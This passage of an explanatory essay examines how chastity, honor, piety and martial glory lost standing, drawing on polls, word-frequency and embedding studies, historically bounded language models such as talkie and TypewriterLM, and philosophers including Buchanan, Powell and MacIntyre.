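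Taylor argues that people needed something else to live for before they could give up religious belief, so science alone doesn't explain the spread of unbelief. He thinks they found it in what he calls exclusive humanism, which accepts no final goal beyond human flourishing. Christians had done much to prepare for this change. Preachers who praised useful work and described a God who mainly wanted human happiness made it easier for their successors to pursue human happiness without him. Hume's test of merit is an early example of exclusive humanism, because it considers only what is good for human beings.

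Some historians doubt that unbelief was so rare. The Inquisition executed an Italian miller known as Menocchio in about 1599 for teaching, among other things, that the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms out of milk. Alec Ryrie argues in *Unbelievers* (2019) that anger and anxiety made ordinary people doubt long before philosophers gave them arguments for it. Taylor can accept that there were many private doubters, since he claims that people could not yet respectably live as unbelievers. But his account covers only the historically Catholic and Protestant parts of Europe and North America, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast for India or Nigeria.

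Recent polls suggest that many believers agree that belief is optional. *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary* (Evans, 2026) reports that 78 percent of Americans believe in God and 31 percent think that belief is necessary to be moral. In Poland the figures are 83 and 16 percent. So most believers in both countries must think that an atheist can be a good person, which Locke doubted. Some people also leave a religion but keep some of its beliefs. Pew Research Center's *Many Religious 'Nones' Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) finds that many of them hold such beliefs, though less often than members of a religion do.

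### Does safety weaken religion?

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart offer a simpler explanation in *Sacred and Secular* (2004). People who grow up with hunger, disease and early death want reassurance that a higher power will look after them. Children who grow up with clinics, pensions and enough to eat take their survival for granted, a feeling the book calls existential security, and they need religion less. Adults mostly keep the beliefs they formed when young, so a country becomes less religious as safer generations replace older ones. But women in poor, religious countries have more children, so the religious share of the world's population can rise even while most rich countries become less religious.

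McCarthy (2019), in *Have a little faith*, notes that religion generally matters more to people in poorer countries than in richer ones. This fits the idea that safety weakens religion, but it can't show that safety is the cause, because rich countries also have more schools, bigger cities and freer media. The Christchurch earthquake of 2011 provides a better test. Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia compared survey answers from the same New Zealanders before and after it, and found that religious affiliation rose among those the earthquake had affected while it fell in the rest of the country.

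In *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), Inglehart reported that people became less religious in 43 of 49 countries between about 2007 and 2019. His explanation connects piety with chastity. Where many children die young, a society needs high birth rates, and religions encourage these by condemning divorce, abortion, homosexuality and contraception. Once most children survive, people tire of these rules and of the churches that defend them.

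The United States has long been hard to reconcile with the theory because it is both rich and fairly religious. Norris and Inglehart answer that Americans are less secure than Europeans, since incomes are more unequal and illness can ruin a family. The sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke proposed instead that the demand for religion hardly changes, and that American churches do well because they have to compete for members. Their theory does not easily explain the religious decline that began in the 1990s, when the churches were competing as hard as ever.

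Other countries fit the security theory poorly. Christian Today's *Religion, prayer most important in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America* lists Estonia, the Czech Republic, Denmark and Switzerland among countries where at most 10 percent of people called religion very important. Estonians and Czechs are poorer than Americans, and their lives have hardly been safer over the past century. Communist governments suppressed their churches, but Poland's communist government failed to suppress the church there. Qatar and Kuwait are among the world's richest countries but remain devout.

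The timing is also in doubt. In a 2018 study, Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson compared generations in about a hundred countries and found that religion usually weakened before economies grew, not after. India is a problem for the theory too. Evans reports that the share of Indians who think belief in God is necessary for morality rose from 70 percent in 2013 to 85 percent in 2025, while India became considerably richer. Norris and Inglehart could reply that most Indian adults grew up poor, so the effect of greater safety will appear later. That might explain why religion hasn't weakened in India, but not why more Indians now think morality requires belief in God. Safety is probably one of several causes, and governments and political movements can counteract its effect.

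### A pause in the decline

American religion has stopped shrinking for now. *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith, 2025) reports that the share of adults who identify with a religion has held at about 70 percent since 2020, and that prayer and attendance show no clear trend. Steady totals could hide large movements in both directions, but Pew Research Center's *Most Americans' Religious Lives Haven't Changed Much in Recent Years* (2026) followed the same 5,835 adults from 2020 to 2025 and found little change for most of them.

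The pause may not last. Smith attributes the earlier decline largely to the deaths of older, more religious people, and the difference between generations is still large. Among the oldest Americans, 59 percent pray every day, compared with 30 percent of those born between 1995 and 2002. If nothing else changes, the deaths of older people will keep lowering the average level of religiosity.

The very youngest adults may be different. Relevant's *Pew*, an article on the newest survey results, reports that 41 percent of Americans aged 18 to 22 attend services at least monthly, compared with 27 percent of those aged 23 to 26. But the younger group included only 443 people, and similar differences have faded before. In 2007 the youngest adults also attended slightly more often than those just above them, but by 2014 they attended less. Many people that age live with their parents and may simply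 go to church with them. *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026) finds no clear evidence that any generation Pew can follow over time has become more religious in recent years.

The Bible Society announced in 2025 that monthly churchgoing in Britain among people aged 18 to 24 had risen from 4 percent in 2018 to 16 percent in 2024, but it has since retracted the report. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) reports that YouGov, which ran the poll, admitted it had not switched on its protections against fraudulent answers. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) uses a random sample and puts weekly attendance at Christian services at 5 percent of adults, down from 8 percent in 2018. Among people under 35 it is 4 percent, much as before. Among those aged 70 and over it has halved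 since 2017, from 18 to 9 percent, so congregations may look younger because fewer older people attend.

### Where most people still rank piety high

Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* reports that about three-quarters of adults or more call religion very important in a dozen of the 36 countries surveyed, and about a quarter or fewer do in another dozen. The share is 97 percent in Bangladesh, 38 percent in the United States, 18 percent in France and South Korea, and 7 percent in Japan.

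People can call religion important without ranking piety high, because they may value it as a comfort and feel no duty to anyone. The question about God and morality comes closer to the old idea of piety, since someone who answers yes thinks that a person without belief lacks something essential. Evans found clear majorities for that answer in seven of 25 countries: 99 percent in Indonesia, 94 in Kenya, 85 in India, 80 in South Africa, 77 in Nigeria, 76 in Turkey and 74 in Brazil. About 2.4 billion people live in those seven countries. The survey did not include Pakistan, Egypt, Ethiopia and many other devout countries. A rough count that includes them suggests that about half the world's people live where most adults call religion very important.

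Even so, the answer linking God and morality became less common in 11 countries between 2022 and 2025, falling from 37 to 21 percent in Germany. Evans reports increases only in India and Indonesia. About half the U.S. public gave this answer in the 2000s. Some of the fall since then may come from Pew's move to online polling, because its telephone polls in 2019 found higher figures than its online poll that year.

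Many governments still treat impiety as a public offense. Pew found that 79 of 198 countries and territories had laws against blasphemy in 2019, and 22 had laws against leaving a religion. In Pakistan, insulting the Prophet Muhammad can carry the death penalty.

### Duty to parents without the theology

In East Asia, piety toward parents has long had its own basis. The Chinese word for it is *xiao*, translated as "filial piety". Confucius complained that people of his time thought it meant feeding their parents. Dogs and horses get fed too, he said, so feeding parents without reverence is no different. When a governor boasted of an upright man who had testified that his father stole a sheep, Confucius answered that in his country fathers and sons covered for each other, a view similar to that of Euthyphro's relatives, who thought a son should not prosecute his father.

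Confucius argued that children owe their parents for their lives and years of care, and he didn't appeal to a creator. Aquinas gives the same reason for duty to parents but adds a debt to God. *Xiao*, or filial piety, had a religious side in sacrifices to dead ancestors, but Confucius said little about spirits. The state still enforced the duty. The Tang dynasty's seventh-century legal code counted unfilial conduct among the ten worst crimes, and a son who accused his father in court could face death by strangulation.

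Reformers attacked filial piety in the early twentieth century. The scholar Wu Yu called it a factory for producing obedient subjects. The writer Lu Xun recalled being horrified as a child by the story of Guo Ju, a model son who decides to bury his small boy alive to leave more food for his own mother.

Filial piety survived these attacks in a milder form. The psychologists Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford distinguish caring for parents out of gratitude and affection from obeying them because of their rank, and researchers generally find that the first has kept more support. Governments have also kept part of the duty in law. Singapore has let elderly parents claim support from their children since the 1990s. A revised Chinese law has required people who live apart from elderly parents to visit them often since 2013, and that year a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her mother at least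 every two months.

Court-ordered visits to parents are not good evidence of reverence, and support for the duty to care for parents has fallen in some places. In South Korean government surveys, the share who said that families should be responsible for aging parents fell from about 90 percent in 1998 to under 30 percent twenty years later. Most of the others wanted the government to share the work or thought parents should look after themselves. Filial piety never depended on belief in God, but it can still weaken when pensions and nursing homes provide the support that children used to provide.

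### Finnis's argument for religion

Finnis keeps religion on his list without assuming that God exists. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he says it is important to think reasonably, and if possible correctly, about where the order of the universe and human freedom come from. He thinks this holds even if there is no God or nobody can know. If there is such a source, a life lived without regard to it is badly disordered, so a person has reason to find out whether there is one and to live accordingly.

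On Finnis's account, an atheist who has thought hard about whether God exists and lives by her answer has shared in the good of religion, while a man who goes to church only to please his employer has not. This account suits a society in which belief is optional, but it may not establish religion as a separate good. Finding out whether God exists belongs to knowledge, and living by the answer belongs to what Finnis calls practical reasonableness, both of which he already lists as basic goods. Religion adds something only if there is a God with whom people can be in harmony, and the argument leaves that open. Finnis also denies that any basic good ranks above the others, so even he does not give religion the first place it had for Aquinas.

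## What word counts and models trained on old texts show

Gallup began polling in 1935 and the General Social Survey in 1972, so no poll can show how highly people ranked piety in 1800 or martial glory in 1900. For those dates, researchers rely on what people wrote. Some count moral words in digitized books, and others study which words appear near them. Several groups have recently trained language models only on old texts, and these models can respond to questions that nobody asked at the time.

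### Counting virtue words

Google has digitized millions of books and publishes how often each word appears each year, as a share of all the words in that year's books. Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America*, used the American books to track moral vocabulary from 1901 to 2000. They expected this vocabulary to become rarer as Americans became more individualistic. Their first study found a decline in ten general words, which according to Doll (2012) included character, conscience, decency and dignity. Their second study tracked the names of fifty virtues. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, in *Twentieth century morality*, report that 74 percent of these became significantly rarer. A column in the Press Herald reports declines of 66 percent for words about courage, 52 percent for humility and 49 percent for gratitude.

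Honor and purity are among the fifty words, as are faith, courage, bravery, sacrifice and fidelity. Piety, chastity and glory are not, so the study can't show what happened to them. That a 2012 list of virtues includes humbleness and dependability but omits piety and chastity is a small sign of how far the two had fallen. The result for honor is also uncertain, because the trends differed from word to word and a fall in most of the fifty doesn't establish a fall in any particular one.

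Michael Prinzing, who works on character education at Wake Forest University, tracked the same fifty words from 1800 to 2022. Their average frequency fell sharply during the nineteenth century, showed no significant change between 1900 and 1999, and has since risen about as fast as it fell in the nineteenth century. He and the Kesebirs probably disagree about the twentieth century because they weighted the words differently. The Kesebirs tested each word separately, so "humbleness" counted as much as "love". Prinzing analyzed the raw frequencies together, which gives common words far more influence. The average can therefore stay level while most virtue words become rarer, as long as the common ones stay common.

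If Prinzing is right about the timing, most of the fall came before the First World War and before reliable contraception, so neither can explain it. The timing fits honor better, since British gentlemen stopped dueling in the mid-nineteenth century.

The recent rise may be partly due to a change in the data. Language Log's *More on trends in the Google ngrams corpus* warned that Google began using digital texts from publishers around 2000, which markedly changed the frequencies of nearly all words. The warning concerned an earlier version of the collection than the one Prinzing used, but the rise he found begins at about the same time.

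The choice of dates can also determine a study's findings. In Language Log's *Ngram morality* (2013), the linguist Mark Liberman compared three studies of this kind and noticed that the periods they covered suited the researchers' politics. An economist who disliked the growth of government dated the trouble from about 1880. A psychologist worried about narcissism dated it from about 1960, although Liberman found that the trends she described were much stronger before 1960 than after.

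### The wider moral vocabulary

Wheeler and colleagues published a larger study in 2019, covering 304 words and word stems in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They took the words from a dictionary psychologists had built around moral foundations theory, which divides moral reactions into five kinds. They scored each word 100 in its peak year and scored its other years in proportion, then averaged the scores of the words in each set. A score of 60 means that the words in a set appeared, on average, 60 percent as often as in their peak years.

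The table gives each set's correlation with the year. A value near +1 means a steady rise, near −1 a steady fall, and near 0 no overall trend.

| Set of words | What it covers | Correlation with year |
|---|---|---|
| Ingroup | loyalty, self-sacrifice, betrayal | +0.97 |
| Fairness | equality, rights, cheating | +0.24 |
| Harm | suffering, cruelty, kindness | −0.06 |
| Authority | obedience, respect, tradition | −0.37 |
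| Purity | sanctity, self-control, innocence | −0.88 |
| General morality | good, bad, moral, evil | −0.92 |

The fairness figure means little, because the words in that set did not rise and fall together. The purity set comes closest to chastity and religious piety, though it also covers physical contagion. Its words became much rarer from 1900 to about 1980, then rebounded sharply. Cosmos' *‘Moral polarisation’ in Anglophone world* quotes the researchers as saying that this reversal roughly coincided with the start of a long period of conservative government in the United States and Britain.

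Americans kept becoming more accepting of premarital sex even as writers returned to the purity words, which people had once used to recommend chastity. Similarly, the authority words peaked in the late 1960s, when many young people were defying their parents, universities and governments. Word counts show how much people wrote about a subject, and people write a great deal about things they are fighting over.

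Each set also mixes words of praise with words of blame. When the whole purity set becomes rarer, writers may be praising purity less and condemning impurity less, which would fit de-moralization. But an average can't show whether the two kinds of word fell equally.

### When a word fades and the good remains

Readers of Liberman's post on Language Log suggested several reasons a moral word might become rarer without any change in what people value. One pointed out that "ought" may have declined because people now say "should". Another argued that most moral talk is implicit. A speaker who would once have called someone's behavior indecent may now say "I would never do that", which condemns it just as clearly without using a moral word.

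Word counts could be misleading about marital fidelity. Most Americans still call affairs wrong, but they are more likely to say that a husband cheated than that he was unchaste, so a fall in the use of "unchaste" would not mean that people had given up the rule. Counts could also hide a decline, because a word can stay common in other senses after people stop admiring the quality it once named. "Honor" appears in sentences about banks honoring checks, and "purity" in sentences about drinking water.

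A third reader, Dan Lufkin, mentioned that the kinds of books in print have changed greatly over a century. If sermons make up a smaller share of a library's books, the word "piety" becomes rarer even when preachers use it as often as ever. This only partly distorts the evidence, because people who care less about piety probably buy fewer sermons.

Liberman and his readers also found that "scoundrel", "rascal", "fiend" and "blackguard" had declined, and that "cad" peaked around 1928. If the decline of virtue words proved that Americans had become worse, the decline of these insults would prove that they had improved. The literary scholar Ted Underwood (2012) wrote in *how not to do things with words* that academic review was failing when journals published sweeping claims about culture based on this kind of evidence.

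### Estimating approval from context

Word counts don't show whether a book praises honor or mocks it. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) tried to detect such differences by measuring how the words appearing near a given word changed between 1800 and 2000.

1. A program turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar neighbors get similar numbers. The program repeats this for every decade and aligns the results, which allows researchers to compare a word's position in the 1850s with its position in the 1950s.
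2. The researchers take words that psychologists have already sorted into good and bad, and average the embeddings in each group. This gives one point for goodness and another for badness.
3. They measure how far the word they are studying lies from each point. If *d*₊ is its distance from the good point and *d*₋ its distance from the bad one, the estimated probability that the texts treat it as good is

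*P*(good) = exp(−*d*₊) / [exp(−*d*₊) + exp(−*d*₋)]

A word at distance 1.0 from the good point and 1.2 from the bad one gets about a 55 percent probability of being good. The same procedure can estimate whether a word has any moral meaning, or which of ten moral categories it belongs to.

Xie and colleagues tested the method by removing words already known to be good or bad, one at a time, and using it to classify them. For the 1990s it was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The histories it produces are also plausible in the cases they show in detail. Slavery starts near the border between good and bad, drops around the American Civil War and moves further toward bad, while democracy becomes steadily more respectable.

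The method's estimates matched the Pew Research Center's 2013 survey of 40 countries less well. The survey covered eight topics, including premarital sex and extramarital affairs, and the correlation between the estimates and the share of people calling each topic acceptable was 0.48. With only eight topics, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance. The estimates also came from English books, while many respondents spoke other languages.

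Honor, piety, chastity and glory do not appear in the researchers' lists of words that changed most, though each list has only ten words. "Humiliation", which has a connection with piety, does appear. It became negative faster than any word except "propaganda". In the nineteenth century people often used it for humbling themselves before God, as when Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a day of national humiliation, fasting and prayer in 1863. Now it nearly always means something cruel that one person does to another. The method correctly detects that the word became more negative, but it can't determine whether people came to despise the old practice or stopped using the word for it.

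The method could also miss much of the decline in the standing of chastity and piety. Its words for goodness include a group for sanctity, and the researchers use the same words for every decade. This amounts to assuming that sanctity was as good in 1990 as in 1800. If writers came to respect sanctity less, the sanctity words would shift along with "chastity" and "piety", the words they are used to measure.

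### Models with a cutoff date

A historically bounded language model is trained only on texts written before a set date, so its knowledge should end there. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and trained it on about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Economic historians had already introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens. The largest of the three is talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The ProgressGym project instead trained modern models further on texts from each century.

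Telling a modern chatbot to answer as if it were 1913 would be much cheaper than training a model on old texts, but the chatbot has already learned what happened later. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six modern models German weather reports from 1500 to 2000 and asked how warm or cold each month had been. Compared with climate historians' ratings, all six models' estimates drifted warmer as the reports became more recent. Removing the dates from the text hardly changed this in the four models they retested, and they suspect that what the models have learned about recent warming affects how they interpret old reports. The drift was small, but if modern knowledge can distort how models read weather reports, it can presumably also distort how they read texts about chastity, a subject on which modern writers have much stronger opinions.

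Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model is also hard. Scanned books carry library stamps and notes that people added decades later. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses, but admit that they could not remove everything. They report that talkie correctly names the US president of 1936, six years after its cutoff.

A second leak occurs when developers teach a model to converse. They normally use examples from modern people or AI systems, and talkie's later training used feedback from a modern system. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by composing TypewriterLM's sample answers almost entirely from words in a single old document, plus a short list of extra words such as "the" and "this". But a modern model wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked.

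The cutoffs do affect the models' predictions. Luo and colleagues gave several models descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability each model assigned to the wording. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat.

### Talking to a model from 1930

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used talkie to change what living people believe about the past, specifically the illusion of moral decline. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert reported in 2023 that people consistently think others are less kind, honest and good than people used to be, yet survey ratings of current morality have stayed about the same over the years. They suggest the illusion arises because people hear mostly bad things about their contemporaries and forget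 the bad parts of the past first.

Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and registered their sample size in advance. They randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern model. After a short conversation with the model, each person played a guessing game. The researchers had turned questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey into unfinished sentences, which both models had already completed. In 1936, for example, Gallup asked about married women who earned money although their husbands could support them. The researchers' sentence described the same situation and left one blank for the verdict and another for the reason. Participants guessed how their model had filled in four such sentences, with up to three tries at each.

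The other eleven sentences concerned contraception, the death penalty, spanking children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns and the employment of openly homosexual teachers. The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve. In talkie's answers, spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Its answer on the death penalty for murder was that it is justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime.

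Before and after the session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating of people a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among participants who used talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today. The gap between the past and present ratings changed by 0.87 points in the talkie group and 0.08 in the other, a difference of 0.79 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). The talkie group at first rated the past 0.80 points above the present, and afterward rated the two almost equally.

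Participants mostly kept their own values. One wrote that the session "made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking."

The experiment shows that an encounter with talkie can lower people's opinion of the past, at least for a few minutes. The researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted. The experiment is weaker evidence that the new opinion is more accurate. The researchers chose the four General Social Survey items from those on which American opinion had changed most, so participants saw the past where it differs most from the present. Most of what they saw was about sex, race, women and punishment, whereas the final question was about kindness and honesty. A man who opposed interracial marriage in 1930 was wrong about something important, but he may still have been honest and kind to his neighbors.

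The participants who used talkie also knew that it was a historical model, and it was smaller than GPT-5.5 and wrote differently. Yakura and colleagues accept that their result combines the effects of these differences with that of the cutoff. They suggest that a better comparison would use a version of talkie with the same design but trained on modern web pages.

Mastroianni and Gilbert's finding does not contradict the decline of the four goods, because their questions were about kindness and honesty. People may be as kind as their great-grandparents were and still care much less about chastity. But the illusion is a reason to distrust personal impressions that people have behaved worse since honor or piety lost standing.

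### Whose opinions the models repeat

Talkie's verdicts agree with the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items. Random guessing would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The test may also slightly understate talkie's accuracy, since some of the polls date from the 1960s and opinion may have changed after 1930.

A model trained on old books reflects the people who wrote books. Yakura and colleagues note that archives over-represent literate people with connections to institutions. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, while less than 0.1 percent comes from the records of London's Old Bailey criminal court, where servants and laborers gave evidence. This imbalance affects what a model can learn about the four goods. Clergymen published on piety and chastity, and gentlemen wrote treatises on the duel, but the Andalusian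 townspeople who enforced their code of honor with nicknames and cowbells left hardly any text for a model to learn from.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the past, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Some require a model to supply a fact or a missing phrase. The hardest require a new passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, such as a contributor to a theosophical magazine in 1903. The researchers set the scale for these so that genuine passages from the period would average 90. The best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, and the conversational version of talkie scored 32.9. The researchers conclude that no model they tested is fully persuasive.

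Talkie did better on a second test, which required no writing. The researchers compared the probability each model gave the genuine answer with the probabilities it gave false or anachronistic ones, and talkie came first among the models they could test this way. It seems to have learned a good deal about how people wrote before 1930, but it is not good at following instructions.

Underwood and colleagues found that the modern models exaggerate whatever in old writing differs from present norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women sometimes become "exaggeratedly pious". A student who asks such a model what Victorians thought about religion or sex may get a caricature that makes the decline of piety and chastity look steeper than it was.

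Other scholars doubt the whole approach. Underwood and colleagues cite Thierry Poibeau, who questions whether a model of texts is a model of the minds behind them, and the historian Benjamin Breen, who has shown that training on nineteenth-century writing does not necessarily give a model one coherent point of view. A person in 1880 held some opinions and rejected others, but a model trained on that decade's writing has learned from both bishops and the atheists who argued with them, and it may express either view.

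Of the twelve sentences that talkie completed, only the one about sex before marriage clearly concerns any of the four goods. Underwood and colleagues describe an experiment that would be better for studying chastity. A researcher could take pieces of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how the probability a model assigns to each one changes with the date, country and type of writing. Underwood and colleagues think no model they tested is good enough for this yet.

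The same design would suit martial glory, because the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs both before and after the First World War. If Mueller is right that praise of war became rare after 1918, a model with a cutoff in the 1920s should assign such praise a lower probability than a model with a 1913 cutoff. But the difference might be small, because the later model may have learned mostly from prewar books.

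## Whether the demotions were moral progress or moral loss

Polls and word counts can show that people stopped admiring chastity, but not whether they were right to stop. They may have corrected a mistake, or they may have lost something valuable and no longer understand what it was. Or perhaps nobody was mistaken, because chastity, honor, piety and martial glory suited conditions that have since ended.

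### The case for progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell describe a kind of moral improvement they call proper de-moralization, in which people rightly stop condemning conduct they used to think immoral. The old rule was a "surplus" constraint, which limited freedom without justification. Their examples include lending money at interest, sex before marriage and refusing to die "for king and country".

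A surplus constraint can outlast the laws that enforced it, because people also enforce it on themselves. A gay man who believes that gay sex is a sin may go without love all his life in a country where nobody would punish him. Buchanan and Powell (2017), in *De-moralization as emancipation*, complain that philosophers who write about liberty have largely neglected this threat.

Of the four goods, chastity best fits Buchanan and Powell's description. People came to judge dueling more harshly, so they count its end as proper moralization, along with the end of footbinding. They also think people now understand honor better. It used to mean chastity and submissiveness in women and readiness to answer insults with violence in men, and in their view it now means something closer to integrity and dignity.

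They say little about piety, though they count greater freedom from religious persecution as progress. They also think people understand morality better once they stop accepting God's command as a sufficient reason for calling something wrong. But Aquinas gave reasons for worship, so this counts against unthinking obedience more than against piety.

Buchanan and Powell don't assume that every relaxation is an improvement. Under the Nazis, many Germans came to think it permissible to treat Jews in ways they had previously thought immoral. Their conditions for calling a de-moralization proper come to roughly this:

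1. Nobody can give a sound justification for the rule, and there is a good moral reason to abandon it. On their liberal view, a justification must appeal in the end to the freedom and welfare of individuals, so tradition or religious authority is not enough.
2. The rule does no important work in support of other rules. Soldiers practice parade-ground movements that are useless in combat because the drill teaches them to obey, and a pointless-looking moral rule might have a similar use.
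3. Enough time has passed to see that abandoning the rule did no serious harm. Conservatives predicted disaster from interracial marriage, same-sex marriage and in vitro fertilization, and it didn't come.
4. Where possible, people abandon the rule in stages or in a few places first, so that they can still reverse the change.

Buchanan and Powell think we can condemn a rule without waiting for this evidence if the rule does horrific harm to people, arbitrarily benefits one group and plainly lacks a justification.

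Some conservatives reply that a rule that has lasted for centuries probably does some good that nobody has noticed, and that societies are too intricate for anyone to remove one rule safely. Buchanan and Powell answer that bad rules can last for many reasons. Dueling continued even when most duelists thought it destructive, because the first man to refuse would be disgraced. They add that if every small change upset everything else, no society could have adapted to new conditions. These are good replies to the claim that all reform is reckless, but they leave open whether any particular rule is safe to drop.

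The rule against premarital sex is a hard case for Buchanan and Powell's third condition. According to US government figures, about 5 percent of American births were outside marriage in 1960, and about 40 percent are now. Children who grow up with one parent are more likely to be poor, though researchers disagree about how much of this the missing parent causes. Buchanan and Powell themselves suggest that shaming unmarried mothers might benefit women overall in a society that gives such mothers no support. But a society can provide that support. Sweden has a higher share of births outside marriage than the United States and much less child poverty, which suggests that the harm depends heavily on what else a country does.

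Buchanan and Powell's argument also depends on the moral standards they use to measure progress. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) raises this problem for every claim of moral progress. Buchanan and Powell openly assume a broadly liberal view. A reader who shares it will accept most of their examples, but someone who thinks God forbids premarital sex will not, and they don't try to persuade him.

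Buchanan and Powell also distinguish mere improvement from moral progress in the fullest sense, which requires people to use or improve their moral abilities. This distinction weakens the case for progress even by liberal standards. In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire, but if he did it only to collect more taxes, they say, it was just an improvement. Much of what happened to the four goods resembles Caracalla's edict. Girls had more premarital sex as contraception improved, and aristocrats lost interest in duels once merchants were fighting them. Such changes may have made life better, but they are poor evidence that people had discovered anything about the worth of chastity or honor.

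### MacIntyre on words that outlive their practices

MacIntyre (1981) argues in *After Virtue* that modern people have kept the vocabulary of morality but lost the way of life that gave it sense. The book opens with a parable, quoted in part in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*, in which people collect the surviving scraps of natural science after a catastrophe has destroyed it. Children memorize parts of the periodic table and recite Euclid's theorems as incantations, and almost nobody realizes that this isn't science. MacIntyre thinks that moral argument is now in a similar state, and that people have only "the simulacra of morality" (quoted in Malik, 2012, *A Book in Progress Part 18*).

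MacIntyre takes his historical example from Polynesia. Captain Cook's sailors thought the islanders lax about sex and were surprised to find that men and women were strictly forbidden to eat together. The islanders said it was taboo, but the sailors could not find out what "taboo" meant. MacIntyre suggests that the islanders no longer knew either. Such rules make sense at first because they belong to a set of beliefs about the world. Once people forget those beliefs, the rules look arbitrary and are easy to abolish. MacIntyre says there was little social consequence when Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819. He thinks "right" and "obligatory" are now like "taboo", because they made sense when people believed in divine law or agreed about the purpose of human life.

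The Hawaiian case is more complicated than this. The king's cousin Kekuaokalani went to war for the old rules and died in battle that December. The rules had also forbidden women to eat pork, bananas and coconuts, and Kaahumanu, the previous king's widow, evidently understood how they affected her and pressed for their abolition. Buchanan and Powell could claim the whole episode as a proper de-moralization. The sailors' failure to get an explanation may not mean that the Hawaiians had none, since most people would struggle to explain their table manners to a foreigner who barely spoke their language.

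MacIntyre's argument is stronger when he applies it to honor and glory. Like Berger, he ties honor to a fixed place in the social order, without which an insult can only hurt someone's feelings. In the Homeric poems, a man's household and community depended on his courage, and glory was the recognition they gave him for excelling in battle or contests. A modern reader who calls Achilles vain may be judging his wish for glory without considering the social order that gave it a purpose.

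Still, readers can understand a good deal of that world. Even people who have never fought can see what was admirable about Thorstein, a man in an Icelandic story MacIntyre retells about the battle of Clontarf in 1014. When the Viking army broke and ran, Thorstein stopped to tie his shoe. An Irish leader asked why he wasn't running, and Thorstein said he couldn't get home that night anyway, since he lived in Iceland. The Irishman spared him for the joke.

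In a prologue written 25 years later, MacIntyre denies that he is nostalgic or that one moral tradition is as good as another. He thinks one tradition can defeat another even though they share no neutral standards. Its members must first learn to think like convinced members of the rival tradition. They then look for problems that the rival cannot solve by its own standards, and show that their own tradition can explain why it fails. The rival's members may never notice the defeat. Some demotions could count as progress by this test. Because Augustine also valued chastity, a family that kills a woman for having been raped has no good answer to his argument that the rape did not take away her chastity.

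### Why people refuse the word "chaste"

Thick concepts, such as "chaste" and "cruel", describe as well as evaluate, whereas thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", hardly describe anything. If we hear that a man was cruel, we know that he made somebody suffer, but if we hear only that he did wrong, we don't know what he did.

People who disagree with the praise or blame in a thick word often avoid the word. In court in 1895, a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde whether a short story was blasphemous. Wilde was willing to call it horrible but replied, "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." Väyrynen (2009), in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, uses this example and asks why a person in Wilde's position doesn't simply answer no.

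His main case is an unmarried couple, Brad and Janet, who abstain from sex and whom the Pope calls chaste. A critic of Catholic sexual morality can't comfortably deny that they are chaste, because that would suggest that they are secretly sleeping together or that real chastity requires purer thoughts than theirs. But if the critic agrees, he seems to admire them for abstaining. He thinks that abstaining doesn't make them any better, and neither answer expresses that. Similarly, a person who denies that a slur applies to someone hasn't objected to the slur itself.

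The approval attached to "chaste" remains when someone adds "not", and Väyrynen takes this as evidence that approval is not part of the word's literal meaning. If it were, critics who think nobody deserves praise for abstaining should be happy to say that nobody is chaste, but they don't usually talk that way. In a later book, Väyrynen (2013) argues that thick concepts in general are not inherently evaluative. This is a minority view, and other philosophers think the description and the evaluation can't be separated.

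A speaker who refuses to call people "chaste" rejects a way of praising them, but his refusal doesn't show that he is right. Väyrynen points out that some fundamentalists might object to using "tolerant" as praise, which would be no reason to think less of tolerance. The refusal also doesn't show that "chaste" describes nothing, since some couples do wait until they marry to have sex.

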